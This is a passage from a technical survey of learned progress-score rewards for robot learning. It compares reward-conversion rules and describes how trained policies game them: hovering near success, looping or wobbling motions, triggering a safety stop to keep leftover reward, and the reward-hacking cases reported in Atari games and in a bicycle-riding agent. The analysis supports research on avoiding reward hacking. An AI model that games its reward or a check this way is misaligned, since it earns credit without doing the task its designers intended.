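| ReTVL with written-in dips | 0.486 | 0.742 | 0.994 |
| ReTVL | 0.740 | 0.967 | 0.987 |

A score that only rose would get every "after" comparison right and every "before" comparison wrong. Robometer comes close to that pattern here, even though its training included rewound videos and its scores correlate strongly with time.

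The variant with written-in dips is the fairest comparison, because it had the same retry marks. It beat the other models on the moments before a mistake but did worse than all of them on the moments after a correction. Qin and colleagues conclude that penalising retries in the labels doesn't reliably teach a model the order of mistaken and recovered states. This is likely because a written-in dip needs an exact depth, and nobody knows how much progress a crooked grasp loses. The invented number then conflicts with the time-based labels of similar frames in clean recordings.

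Better scores led to better policies. Qin and colleagues split a separate set of flawed demonstrations into short runs of actions and trained policies to imitate them, weighting each run by the change in score from its start to its end. Across the four tasks, the policies succeeded in 33 of 80 trials with equal weights, 50 with weights from RECAP-Value, and 64 with weights from ReTVL. ReTVL gave the actions that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for RECAP-Value.

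For a jammed peg, these comparisons would have the right sign. An annotator would mark the moment when the robot starts to pull back, so the score would have to drop as the peg stuck and rise as it came out. Rewinding trains the opposite response to almost the same frames. This is a prediction, because none of the four tasks involves inserting a peg.

The method also assumes that corrections work. If the robot withdraws the peg and jams it again at the same angle, the training pairs still require the score to rise during the withdrawal. Qin and colleagues list unsuccessful corrections and exploratory retries among the patterns their assumption may not cover. They have used the scores only to weight existing recordings. A robot that practised with ReTVL as its reward might learn to start unnecessary corrections, but no experiment has tested this.

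### Labelling events in real attempts

*Event2Reward* applies the idea of relative labels to a wider range of events and to failed attempts. It started from about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, roughly two thirds of them failures. The paper objects to rewinding because a reversed success can't show a state that never occurred in the original. For example, playing a successful lift backwards shows the gripper returning the cup to the table, but never shows the cup lying on its side behind the stove.

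Annotators mark what happened and choose a reference moment just before it. The type of event then sets a limit on the score:

- During a stall, the score should stay within 0.02 of the reference.
- If the robot makes no further progress before the recording ends, the score shouldn't exceed the reference.
- After a setback with no recovery, the score should be at least 0.1 below the reference.
- During a setback that the robot later repairs, the score should normally be at least 0.1 below both the reference and the score after recovery.

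The loss is the square of any violation. Suppose a robot drops a cup when the score is 0.6 and later picks it up again, returning to 0.6. With a margin of 0.1, the score should be at most 0.5 while the cup lies on the table. A score of 0.45 therefore gives zero loss, and a score of 0.55 gives a loss of 0.05², or 0.0025. The margin is a training setting, not an estimate of how much progress is lost when the cup drops. Time-based labels from clean successes determine the rest of the scale.

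Annotators judge these events by the state of the task, not by the robot's movement. Waiting doesn't count as a stall if the task requires it, and moving again doesn't count as recovery until the robot has restored what it lost. In ReTVL, by contrast, the score has to rise as soon as a correction begins.

The judgements are not always obvious, even to an annotator who has the whole video. A language model and independent human annotators chose the same main category for 87.56% of 8,146 recordings from one source. Reviewers examined the disagreements and other doubtful cases, and 14 recordings remained unresolved.

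In a controlled experiment on four tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, policies trained with time-based labels alone averaged 19.6% success over the course of training. Adding the local event relations raised this to 36.7%. Adding comparisons between whole successful and failed recordings instead gave 19.4%, and using the same mix of recordings with the relation loss switched off gave 19.1%. The improvement therefore came from the local relations rather than the extra data.

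The model improved less than the policies did. On held-out recordings of setbacks without recovery, it satisfied 54.47% of the relations, up from 41.62% with time-based labels alone. A version trained further on relations alone satisfied 58.86%, but its scores within a recording varied by only about 0.002, too little to guide a policy even when their order was correct.

Across four LIBERO task sets, the full system beat the best alternative reward model in each by 10 to 14 percentage points. On three real insertion tasks (a power plug, a memory module and an Ethernet plug), policies trained with its reward for 30 minutes reached 60.0% success, compared with 37.8% for Robometer's reward and 23.3% for a success reward alone. Both learned reward models had adapted to each task using the same ten recordings, and marking the events in the five flawed recordings took about a minute.

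Jams happen during insertion, so these results come closest to testing a needed reversal, but none of the four relations describes one. An annotator who counts a half-inserted peg as an achievement would mark its withdrawal as a setback, and the model would learn to lower the score. If the annotator instead saw the jam as a lack of advancement, they would mark a stall, and the score would stay level. The second reading fits the annotation rules better, because a crooked peg has achieved little that the robot could lose. Under that reading, the robot would avoid the penalty that causes problems for FLORA, but it would still earn nothing for the withdrawal.

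The first stage of this system's training also still includes some clips played in reverse, each labeled with the progress of the frame it ends on. The label on a reversed whiteboard stroke would therefore conflict with the label on a real return stroke here as well.

### A false fall that came from the instruction

Some false drops in a progress score are unrelated to how the training labels treat backward motion. In a coffee-making example reported by Liang and colleagues, Robometer's score stagnated or fell when the instruction was "Make coffee", but rose steadily when the instruction was more detailed.

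The fall likely happened because the short instruction didn't say which steps belonged to the task. A robot making coffee may have to open a lid that it will later close, or move away from the cup to fetch something. A two-word instruction gives a model little basis for counting these steps as progress. This is one example, but it suggests that describing the steps and seeing whether the fall disappears is an easy check to make before collecting new labels.

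A longer instruction might help with the peg if it mentioned that a jammed peg has to come out first. It would help less with the whiteboard, because "Wipe the board four times" gives the total number of strokes, but the model would still have to identify the current stroke.

### When the frames are identical

Event labels work when the camera shows a difference that the model hasn't yet learned to interpret. A marker on the table looks different from a marker in the gripper, and a few labeled drops can teach the model that this change is a loss of progress. If two situations look the same to the model, neither comparisons nor time-based labels can separate them.

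ReTVL's loss shows why. Suppose the same pair of clips, a peg in the hole and a peg on its way out, occurs many times in training. In a share q of these cases the withdrawal is progress, and in the rest it is a loss. If nothing else constrains the two scores, the loss is smallest when the second clip's score exceeds the first's by

c log(q / (1 − q))

When half of withdrawals are progress (q = 1/2), the gap is zero and the score stays flat. When only one in ten is progress, the gap is about −2.2c, so the score falls for every withdrawal, including one that frees a jammed peg. Labelling each jam correctly gives the right value of q, but the model still has to assign the same score change to needed withdrawals and real setbacks.

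A jam leaves evidence outside the current frame. The peg stops while the arm is still pushing, and a model that receives the last second or two of video could detect this as the withdrawal begins. A force sensor would register the jam directly, but Liang and colleagues point out that Robometer has no access to contact forces. The whiteboard task requires a longer record, either video from the start of the wiping or a running count of the strokes.

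## How progress scores become rewards, and how a policy can exploit them

A wrong progress score harms a policy only when a training algorithm turns it into a reward, and the harm depends on the conversion rule. With the sawtooth score from the whiteboard example, one rule lets a robot earn reward forever by wiping a clean board, while another gives it no reason to begin a second stroke.

The table compares five rules. The score is p before a step and p′ after it, m is the highest score so far in the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. On the whiteboard, the score rises from 0.375 to 0.625 over a 100-step stroke and drops back to 0.375 as the next stroke begins. In the peg example, it falls from 0.84 to 0.70 as the robot backs the jammed peg out to the mouth of the hole, and returns to 0.84 when the peg is halfway in again. The amounts are sums of the rewards before the training algorithm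 discounts them.

| Rule | Reward for one step | First stroke | Each later stroke | Peg out, then halfway in again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | p′ | About 50 | About 50 | 0.70 to 0.84 per step |
| Signed change | p′ − p | 0.25 | −0.25, then +0.25 | −0.14, then +0.14 |
| Positive part of the change | max(0, p′ − p) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0, then +0.14 |
| Potential-based shaping | γp′ − p, added to a task reward | About −0.25 | About −0.5 | −0.14, then +0.14, less about 0.008 per step |
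| Highest-so-far rule | max(0, p′ − m) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

### Paying the score at every step

The simplest rule uses the progress score itself as the reward. Success normally ends an attempt and stops the reward, so a robot can earn more by staying close to success than by succeeding.

Suppose an attempt lasts at most 500 steps and the score is accurate, rising by 0.01 per step. A robot that finishes at step 100 has a return of

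0.01 + 0.02γ + 0.03γ² + … + 1.00γ⁹⁹ ≈ 26.8

A robot that stops at a progress score of 0.9 earns 23.1 on the way there. It then receives 0.9 at each of the remaining 410 steps, which adds 35.8 after discounting. Its return is 58.9, more than twice as much, even though it never completes the task. A more accurate estimator would not help, because every score in this example is correct.

A success bonus can reverse the preference if it is large enough. The bonus arrives at step 100, where discounting reduces it to 0.37 of its face value, so a bonus B has to satisfy

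26.8 + 0.37B > 58.9

The bonus B must therefore exceed about 87 to make stopping at a score of 0.9 the worse choice. Stopping at 0.99 earns more reward than stopping at 0.9, so beating it takes a bonus of more than 96. Hovering would still be the best policy with a bonus of 10, even though the score never exceeds 1.

Another fix is to keep giving the robot a score of 1 after it succeeds, until step 500. The return is then 62.7 for finishing and 62.4 for stopping at 0.99. This correctly ranks finishing higher, but an estimator that scored the unfinished state just over 0.01 too high would reverse the order.

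This example has the same discount factor and step limit as *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which uses them with a per-step score and no success bonus. *RoboLongR* acknowledges that such a return can favour long, high-scoring attempts that never finish.

Wiping the whiteboard earns an average of 0.5 per step whether or not any dirt remains. A robot could earn more by slowing down at the end of a leftward stroke, where the score is close to 0.625.

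*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses the underlying mistake of using a forecast of success as the reward. A progress score is such a forecast, because it is high in states from which success is near. Reinforcement learning already computes forecasts of this kind, called values, from the reward. Using a value as the reward means rewarding the agent for being about to succeed.

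Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal with a large reward M before returning to the common state. Let M be 20 and let the wait last 100 steps on average. Suppose a flawed reward function assigns 1 instead of −1 to the intermediate state. Under that function, an agent that keeps reaching the goal averages about 0.21 per step, while one that stays in the intermediate state averages 1. The second agent's true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

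Marklund and colleagues prove that when the goal's reward is large enough and the wait long enough, mixing even a small fixed share of value into the reward produces this outcome. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely revisit the goal but can easily remain in a promising state that gives little reward. A robot task that ends at success has both properties.

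### Paying for changes in the score

The signed change, p′ − p, gives no reward for standing still. Without discounting, the rewards over an attempt add up to the final score minus the initial one, so a robot can't increase its total by hovering or moving in circles.

However, this rule is only as good as the scores. On the whiteboard, four strokes earn the same total of 0.25 as one stroke, because each new stroke begins with a loss of 0.25. Discounting makes the second stroke a net loss, because the 0.25 is lost at once, while the recovery is spread over 100 steps and is worth only about 0.16 when the stroke begins. Together, the three strokes after the first have a discounted return of about −0.14.

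A separate reward for a clean board would arrive 300 steps later, discounted to about 5% of its original value. It would have to exceed 2.8 to make finishing the board better than stopping after one stroke, so with a success reward of 1, the best policy wipes once and stops.

Keeping only the positive part of the change, max(0, p′ − p), removes the penalty for starting a new stroke or withdrawing a jammed peg. But a robot can now lose progress without penalty and get a reward for regaining it. Each whiteboard stroke adds 0.25 to the total reward, with no limit on the number of strokes, so forty strokes across a board that is already clean add 10.

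A robot can earn reward faster by making shorter movements. Near the left edge, the two-frame estimator from the whiteboard example outputs about 0.375 when the sponge moves right and about 0.625 when it moves left. A robot that wobbled the sponge there would collect nearly 0.25 each time it turned back to the left. If one wobble took ten steps, the robot would earn about ten times as much per step as from full strokes. The estimator couldn't distinguish the wobble from real strokes, because every pair of frames in the wobble also occurs in a real stroke.

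This exploit doesn't require aliasing. Even with perfect scores, a robot could repeatedly lift a block and put it down, collecting a reward for every lift. It could do something similar with the jammed peg, earning 0.14 each time it withdraws and reinserts it.

Because of random error in the scores, a robot earns reward even when it does nothing. Suppose a motionless robot's score has independent, normally distributed error at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The positive part of the change in score then averages 0.01/√π, or about 0.0056 per step. Over 500 steps this adds up to 2.8, while a steady, accurate rise from 0 to 1 earns 1. Errors on a motionless scene are probably less independent than this, which would reduce the reward.

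The classic case of a policy exploiting a progress reward is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

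If the goal is far away, half of each such circle brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer, and moving away during the other half brings no penalty. A bicycle is also physically stable when it travels in circles of the right size, which probably made the exploit easier to find. The reward was hand-written, so the case shows that the conversion rule can cause looping even without errors from a learned estimator.

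### Why changes in a potential cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" in added rewards to rewards that do not come from a *potential*. A potential Φ is a function that assigns one number to each state. Potential-based shaping keeps the task reward and adds, for a step from state s to state s′,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the progress score as the potential, this is γp′ − p. The cancellation is easiest to see without discounting. If a robot goes from A to B to C and back to A, the added rewards are

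[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so if the bicycle rode in a circle, the loss on the way out would equal the gain on the way back.

The factor γ in F makes the terms cancel when later rewards count for less. For an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

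The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term from the second, and the later brackets cancel in the same way. If the attempt continues indefinitely, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. That value depends only on the starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy under the task reward remains the best.

A loop of n steps that returns to state s adds −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), the same amount as standing still at s for n steps, so looping has no advantage over waiting. This formula also explains the negative entries for shaping in the table. The robot loses about 0.5 on each later wiping stroke, but if it kept the sponge still at a score of 0.625, it would lose about 0.625 over the same 100 steps.

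*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless more is known about the task. An added reward of another form can still be harmless in a particular case, but this has to be shown for that case.

The theorem does not require the potential to be accurate. Even the sawtooth score is a valid potential, since it depends only on the sponge's position and direction. If the robot also receives a true reward for a clean board, the best policy still cleans the board.

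### What the guarantee requires

The first requirement is a separate, correct task reward. Without one, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-based shaping with a learned progress score. On real robots, the task reward also comes from that score, and the robot receives a reward of 1 when its estimated progress reaches 0.95. This saves a person from watching every attempt, but shaping then preserves the best policy for reaching a score of 0.95, which may differ from the best policy for the task. If the estimator gave a half-seated peg a score of 0.96, the robot would collect the full success reward. By contrast, *Event2Reward* adds its shaping term to a reward from the environment.

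The end of an attempt needs separate treatment because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish when T is small. Suppose a peg reaches a score of 0.9 at step 90 but needs 200 more steps of careful alignment, and the success reward is 1. Finishing at step 290 gives a discounted task reward of 0.055 and a leftover of 0.054. Triggering a safety stop at step 90 would instead give a leftover of 0.36, more than three times the total for finishing.

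The usual remedy, which *Event2Reward* adopts, is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the task. The safety stop is then worth nothing, and finishing is worth 0.055, the same as under the task reward alone. The robot loses its accumulated potential in the final step, so moving from 0.99 to success adds −0.99. The success reward of 1 only just outweighs this, but the robot has already received the credit on the way up.

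If the algorithm treats a time limit as the end of the task, the potential must be zero there too. If it treats the limit as an interruption and estimates the rewards that would have followed, the last state should keep its potential.

The potential also has to be a function of the state, including any history that the score uses. In the jammed demonstration, an estimator with memory could correctly score a peg halfway into the hole at 0.5 on the first try and 0.9 on the second. The sum over an attempt still cancels, as long as each step starts with the score that the previous step ended with. But many algorithms also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from the current state. Shaping lowers that return by 0.5 on the first try and 0.9 on the second. A critic that receives only the current image can't distinguish the two, so it predicts an average that is wrong for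 both.

Estimators that compare two frames can break the rule more seriously, because their outputs may not come from any potential. Suppose such a model outputs +0.10 when a sponge moves right and −0.08 when it moves back. Using these outputs directly as rewards would give the robot a net reward of 0.02 for every back-and-forth movement.

Combining the outputs into a running score first doesn't remove the problem. Under VLAC's update rule, in which the new v equals v + c(1 − v), each back-and-forth movement multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by 0.9 × 1.08, or 0.972. After 100 repetitions, a running score that started at 0 would reach 0.94 without any progress on the task. Six more would take it past 0.95, the threshold at which Tan and colleagues declare success.

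Robo-Dopamine partly protects against this by averaging a running total with two direct comparisons, one with the starting scene and one with a picture of the goal. The comparisons limit the drift, but the running total still makes the score depend partly on the route.

Finally, the guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. Across ten simulated tasks, Tan and colleagues' method ended at 81.0% success, close to the 79.9% reached with a success reward alone. But it needed 395 attempts to reach 80% of its final level, compared with 560 for the success reward. We would expect this pattern from the theorem if the potential is useful.

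Shaping preserves the optimum, but a poor potential can slow training, so a policy may never reach that optimum within a fixed budget. In *Event2Reward*'s comparison on the LIBERO-Goal tasks, policies trained with only the success reward reached 66.4% success within the training budget. Adding shaping from Robometer's scores lowered this to 56.4%, and shaping from Robo-Dopamine's scores lowered it to 64.0%. On the LIBERO-Object tasks, the same two models raised success from 47.4% to 60.6% and 57.6%, respectively.

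### The payment left in plain differences

The signed change looks almost identical to potential-based shaping, and with γ = 0.99 the missing factor seems negligible. The difference between them is

p′ − p = (γp′ − p) + (1 − γ)p′

A plain difference therefore equals a shaping term plus a bonus of 1% of the current score at every step. This bonus encourages hovering, as the per-step reward did, but more weakly.

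Tan and colleagues reach the same result by adding up the discounted differences over an endless attempt:

−p₀ + (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

They conclude that the robot will seek a high-scoring state and stay there instead of risking the final step, and they call this a semantic trap. Their formula leaves out a final term, γᵀ⁻¹p_T, which disappears only if the attempt never ends. In the hovering example, plain differences give a return of 0.63 to the robot that finishes at step 100 and 0.60 to the one that stops at a progress score of 0.9. Without the final term, the returns would be 0.26 and 0.59, and hovering would look better than finishing. Plain differences therefore don't always favour hovering when success ends the attempt.

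They do discourage risk, as Tan and colleagues also argue. Suppose a robot has reached 0.9 and can try a final insertion that succeeds with probability q. Success brings a task reward of 1, and failure sends the score to 0 with no second chance. Under plain differences, standing still earns nothing, and trying has an expected reward of

q(0.1 + 1) − 0.9(1 − q) = 2q − 0.9

The robot should try only if its chance of success is above 45%. With potential-based shaping and a zero potential at the end, trying is worth

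q(1 − 0.9) − 0.9(1 − q) = q − 0.9

and standing still indefinitely is worth −0.9. Any chance of success now makes trying worthwhile, as it should, because the unfinished task is worth nothing.

Across three real-robot tasks, Tan and colleagues' full method averaged 85.0% success. Removing the potential-based shaping reduced this to 41.3%, and they report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stall there. The drop is good evidence that the form of the reward matters even when the scores come from the same estimator. It is weaker evidence that stalling was the cause, because an average success rate doesn't show how many of the failures were stalls.

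### Paying only for a new highest score

The highest-so-far rule, max(0, p′ − m), gives a total reward of at most 1 per attempt, so a policy can't keep gaining reward by repeating a loop. Wobbling the sponge earns 0.25 once and then nothing. The motionless robot with random scoring errors would typically earn about 0.03 over 500 steps instead of 2.8. The rule also doesn't penalize withdrawing a jammed peg or starting another stroke.

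However, the rule gives no reward for the second, third and fourth strokes, because none of them raises the score above the 0.625 reached in the first. Only a separate success reward encourages the robot to continue. An early overestimate has a similar effect on any task. If the score jumps to 0.8 by mistake in the first second, the robot earns no more progress reward until the score passes 0.8. FLORA's milestone bonuses also reward only new highs, but at fixed thresholds, and RARM adds a test of the estimator's confidence.

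The highest-so-far rule also doesn't penalize real setbacks. In *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid climbs a ladder, replaces a light bulb and puts the old one in a crate. The paper notes that if the reward for disposal followed this rule, the robot could carry the old bulb almost to the crate, drop it and keep nearly all the credit. *Fiatlux* uses the signed change for that part of the task, so the credit depends on where the bulb ends up.

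The reward for height in a separate climbing task uses the highest-so-far rule. Each new centimetre is rewarded once, and climbing the same rungs again adds nothing. A fall ends the attempt and has its own penalty, so the height reward doesn't need to decrease as well. Completion bonuses are also given only once, because a bulb stays in its socket after the robot has inserted it, and a bonus at every step would reward the robot for waiting.

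These design arguments are sensible, but the baseline results in *Fiatlux* don't test them, because none of the evaluated policies had learned from these rewards. The progress measures are also hand-written distances. Bushuyeu and colleagues describe their signed change as potential-based shaping, but it omits the discount factor γ, so the shaping guarantee holds exactly only when there is no discounting.

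The highest-so-far rule depends on history even if the score does not. The same image can bring a reward in one attempt and none in another, depending on m, the highest score so far, so the state has to include m for the reward to be predictable. With m in the state, the reward is m′ − m. The potential-based form, γm′ − m, would keep the best policy unchanged while still letting the robot withdraw a peg without losing potential.

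### Exploits observed with learned rewards

The clearest example of looping under a learned reward comes from Atari games. Marklund and colleagues describe 2018 experiments in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play these games with learned reward functions. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, and kept accumulating learned reward but not game score. It sometimes jumped towards the suspect and missed, so Marklund and colleagues suggest that the reward model was rewarding near misses.

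In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high in a state that normally comes just before success. As in the three-state example, the agent could remain on the rung indefinitely but collect the key only once.

Those reward models learned from human preferences and demonstrations, not from time-based progress labels. These results show that a policy can find both loops and hovering points in a learned reward, but they don't show how often this happens with a progress estimator on a robot.

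The robot evidence is less direct. None of the robot experiments described so far shows a policy collecting a learned progress reward by repeating a useless motion. Tan and colleagues report stalling, and the main other case is in *CriticHack*, where the policy opens the wrong drawer without repeating any movement.

This is weak evidence that such loops are rare. Most of the experiments used tasks without repeated strokes, and many started from policies that already succeeded some of the time, which leaves less reason to explore strange movements. The reported results were also mainly success rates, in which a robot that wiped the same clean patch until the time limit would look like an ordinary failure.

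## Paying only for new and confident progress

*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a cube-lifting experiment in which the policy received reward at every step for the cube's height. The policy learned to hover at an intermediate height without completing the lift. The remedy was to apply the highest-so-far rule to the cube's height.

Height is measured directly, so a new maximum is real. A learned estimator can output a new maximum by mistake, and a policy can collect reward for the same mistake once in every attempt. Several methods therefore also require the new maximum to be credible.

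### Matching an attempt to one demonstration

The estimator in RARM compares two five-frame clips and outputs a similarity score. It learned from ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot recordings. Training raised the score for two clips from the same short stretch of video and lowered it for clips from different stretches. Training also lowered the score when a clip from the same stretch was played backwards, which taught the model to distinguish directions of motion.

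RARM needs one successful demonstration of a new task. It cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and again uses a time-based label, giving each clip j a progress value πⱼ based on its position in the recording. During practice, it compares the robot's latest clip with every demonstration clip and selects the best match. RARM can therefore still match the robot to the right point in the demonstration if the robot moves more slowly than the demonstrator, pauses, or recovers from an error.

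There is always a best match, even when the robot is doing something that the demonstration never shows. RARM therefore also checks how strong the match is. A single cutoff would not work, because clips of distinctive motion attract higher scores than clips in which little happens. Instead, RARM compares the demonstration with itself, finds the highest score mⱼ that each clip attracts, and sets that clip's threshold at

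δⱼ = mⱼ − 0.5

The same margin of 0.5 applies to every clip and every task. If p is the progress reached so far, the reward for a best match j is

- 1, if the match score is at least δⱼ and πⱼ is greater than p, in which case p becomes πⱼ
- 0 otherwise, and p stays the same

A weak match never lowers p. *RARM* justifies this by noting that failures during training often appeared as the loss of any confident match rather than as a reliable move backwards through the demonstration. Like other highest-so-far rules, this one therefore ignores real setbacks as well as needed reversals.

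Every advance earns the same reward. A false jump from 0.1 to 0.9 and a real move from 0.10 to 0.12 both earn 1, so one bad match can't bring a large reward. But a robot that passes through all 50 clips of a demonstration can earn about twice as much as one that skips every second clip.

*APEX* uses a similar all-or-nothing rule for its climbing humanoid, with a penalty at every step that fails to set a new best position. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so the robot has no reason to rush and can wait until a foot is stable. Because the rule uses a measured position, a robot could in principle avoid the penalty for a long time by improving in tiny amounts. RARM, by contrast, has a fixed number of clips, which limits how often it can give a reward.

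### Policies trained with RARM

The simulated tests covered four short tasks from Meta-World and five long ones from LIBERO. Each policy trained from scratch for a million steps on a success reward plus a reward model's output, with five runs per method. RARM gave the best results overall. Several other models eventually produced useful policies on the short tasks, but RARM led by a wide margin on the long ones.

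In another test on long LIBERO tasks, the experimenters displaced the robot's arm mid-attempt. Without a displacement, policies trained with RARM succeeded 95.6% of the time and those trained with Robometer 48.8%. After a 20 cm displacement, the rates were 48.2% and 23.7%. Both kept about half of their original success rate, so the gap at this distance mostly reflects RARM's policies being better even without a displacement. At 10 cm, RARM's policies showed some sign of better recovery, keeping 83% of their original success rate compared with 71% for Robometer's.

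The starting policy on a real two-armed robot was π0. Its weights stayed fixed, and the algorithm learned to choose the random input from which π0 generates movements. The table gives successes in 30 trials, before practice and after 90 practice attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
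| Pass a container between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt in three stages | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

An unreliable progress reward can be worse than none. On the container-passing task, policies trained with Robometer did worse than policies trained with only a success reward after 30, 60 and 90 attempts. On the shirt-folding task, where success is rare, a good progress reward helped, but the benefit took time to appear. After 30 attempts, policies trained with RARM and policies trained with Robometer had each reached only 4 successes in 30.

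These comparisons change the estimator and the reward rule together, so they can't show how much the rule contributed. A better test on all nine simulated tasks kept RARM's clip comparison but used the highest similarity score as the reward at every step. The resulting policies did worse, so the rule accounts for part of the improvement. On one LIBERO task and one Meta-World task, removing only the confidence threshold also made the policies worse. A very strict threshold did too, because progress then rarely updated and the reward became nearly sparse. None of the tasks involves repeated strokes.

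### How one false reading blocks later rewards

*RARM* also compares reward models on one successful and one failed cloth-folding attempt. So that the models could be compared fairly, each attempt earned a reward of 1 whenever the model's progress estimate exceeded its previous maximum. The table shows the failed attempt's total as a share of the successful attempt's.

| Reward model | Failed total / successful total |
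|---|---|
| RARM | 0.50 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| GVL | 0.97 |
| RARM without its threshold | About 1.89 |

VIP measures progress by how close an image is to a picture of the goal, and GVL uses a general vision-language model to estimate progress for shuffled video frames.

In the last row, removing the filter may have cancelled real rewards as well as adding false ones, because under a highest-so-far rule a false reading cancels later rewards. Suppose a demonstration has 20 clips. A successful attempt matches clips 1 to 3, and then a bad match puts it at clip 17. It earns nothing when it actually passes through clips 4 to 16, and only three more rewards for clips 18 to 20, for a total of 7. A failed attempt that drifts through weak matches to clips 1 to 13 in order earns 13, or 1.86 times as much. The published totals don't show whether this happened,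 but it explains how a failure could earn nearly twice as much as a success.

These ratios come from paired example rollouts, so they illustrate a fault but don't measure how common it is. The correct ratio also depends on how much of the folding the failed attempt completed. Counting new maxima puts some models at a disadvantage, because a score that rises to 0.4 in 30 small steps earns as much as one that rises to 1 in 30 larger steps.

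Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, describe the same fault and a repair. Their reward is the increase in the highest score so far from a vision-language model, which sometimes mistakes another object for the one the robot is looking for. Take their example of five consecutive scores:

0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2

The third score earns 0.8, and all later real progress can earn at most 0.1. After the attempt ends, the repair compares each score with the median of its neighbours. The neighbours of 0.9 have a median of 0.15, and the method discards the 0.9 because the gap of 0.75 is too large. The rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0, which leaves 0.8 for later progress.

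This works for isolated spikes, but if the model misidentifies the object during most of the window, the median rises too and the false score remains. The experiments were also a weak test of the rule, because Yong and colleagues used this reward only for the first 200,000 steps, to initialise the network that predicts returns. Training then continued for tens of millions of steps without it, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit an error.

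A confidence threshold can also stand alone, without a highest-so-far rule. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, found that irrelevant movements often earn small positive rewards from an image-text similarity model, and that a policy can accumulate these instead of doing the task. Their method records the scores from the first 10,000 steps of training and sets a threshold θ at a chosen quantile. The reward is then

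σ(κ(score − θ))

where σ is the logistic function and κ sets how sharply the reward rises around θ. This removes most of the reward for irrelevant movement. But a robot that hovers in a state well above the threshold still receives almost 1 at every step.

### Lowering scores on the policy's own attempts

PROGRESSOR deals with false high scores by changing the estimator while the robot practices. The estimator initially learns only from successful demonstrations, but a robot that moves almost at random soon produces scenes that appear in none of them. The estimator may score those scenes far too high.

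Part of the protection is in the reward itself, which lowers the predicted mean μ when the prediction is uncertain. At each step it is

μ − 0.4H

where H is the entropy of the predicted distribution, which grows with the standard deviation. With the mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.29 from the whiteboard example, the reward is 0.43. The same mean with a standard deviation of 0.05 would give 1.13. The penalty reflects the ambiguity, but it is the same on every stroke, so it gives the robot no reason to continue or to stop.

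The other part is a training step that Ayalew and colleagues call push-back. At intervals, the method takes frames from the policy's recent attempts and trains the model to lower its current estimate for each of them to

0.9μ

It also keeps training on the demonstrations with their usual labels, which should keep the scores of expert behaviour high.

A simplified calculation shows what happens to correct behaviour. Suppose that frames from the policy look exactly like demonstration frames with label y, that there are equal numbers of each, and that both losses act as squared errors. The demonstrations pull the score up in proportion to y − μ, and push-back pulls it down in proportion to 0.1μ. The two balance when

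μ = y / 1.1

which is about 9% below the label. If frames from the policy outnumber the demonstration frames by ten to one, the balance falls to half of the label.

Unfamiliar behaviour has no demonstrations to keep its score from falling. Suppose a robot learns to free a jammed peg by twisting it, which no demonstrator did. If the frames showing the twist start with a score of 0.7 and the model fully learns each new target, ten rounds of push-back reduce the score to 0.24. Push-back would lower the score of this useful discovery just as it lowers the score of random flailing.

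Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six simulated Meta-World tasks, using the learned reward in place of the environment's. Push-back helped substantially on several tasks, especially opening a door and hammering. On the simplest task, reaching a position, the policy's return peaked a tenth of the way through training and then fell. The fall was less pronounced without push-back, and Ayalew and colleagues suggest that the method had begun to penalise behaviour close to the expert's. Their real-robot experiments used fixed recordings and no push-back, so the evidence for push-back comes from simulation.

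*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) had already pointed out that a policy's attempts stop being reliable examples of failure once it begins to succeed, and proposed treating them as an unlabelled mixture. *RoboLongR* takes its corrections from failed runs instead. By contrast, *ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) pulls predictions for all of the policy's attempts towards a distribution with a mean of zero and a wide spread, which gives successful attempts an even lower target than PROGRESSOR does.

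### Credit for progress in failed attempts

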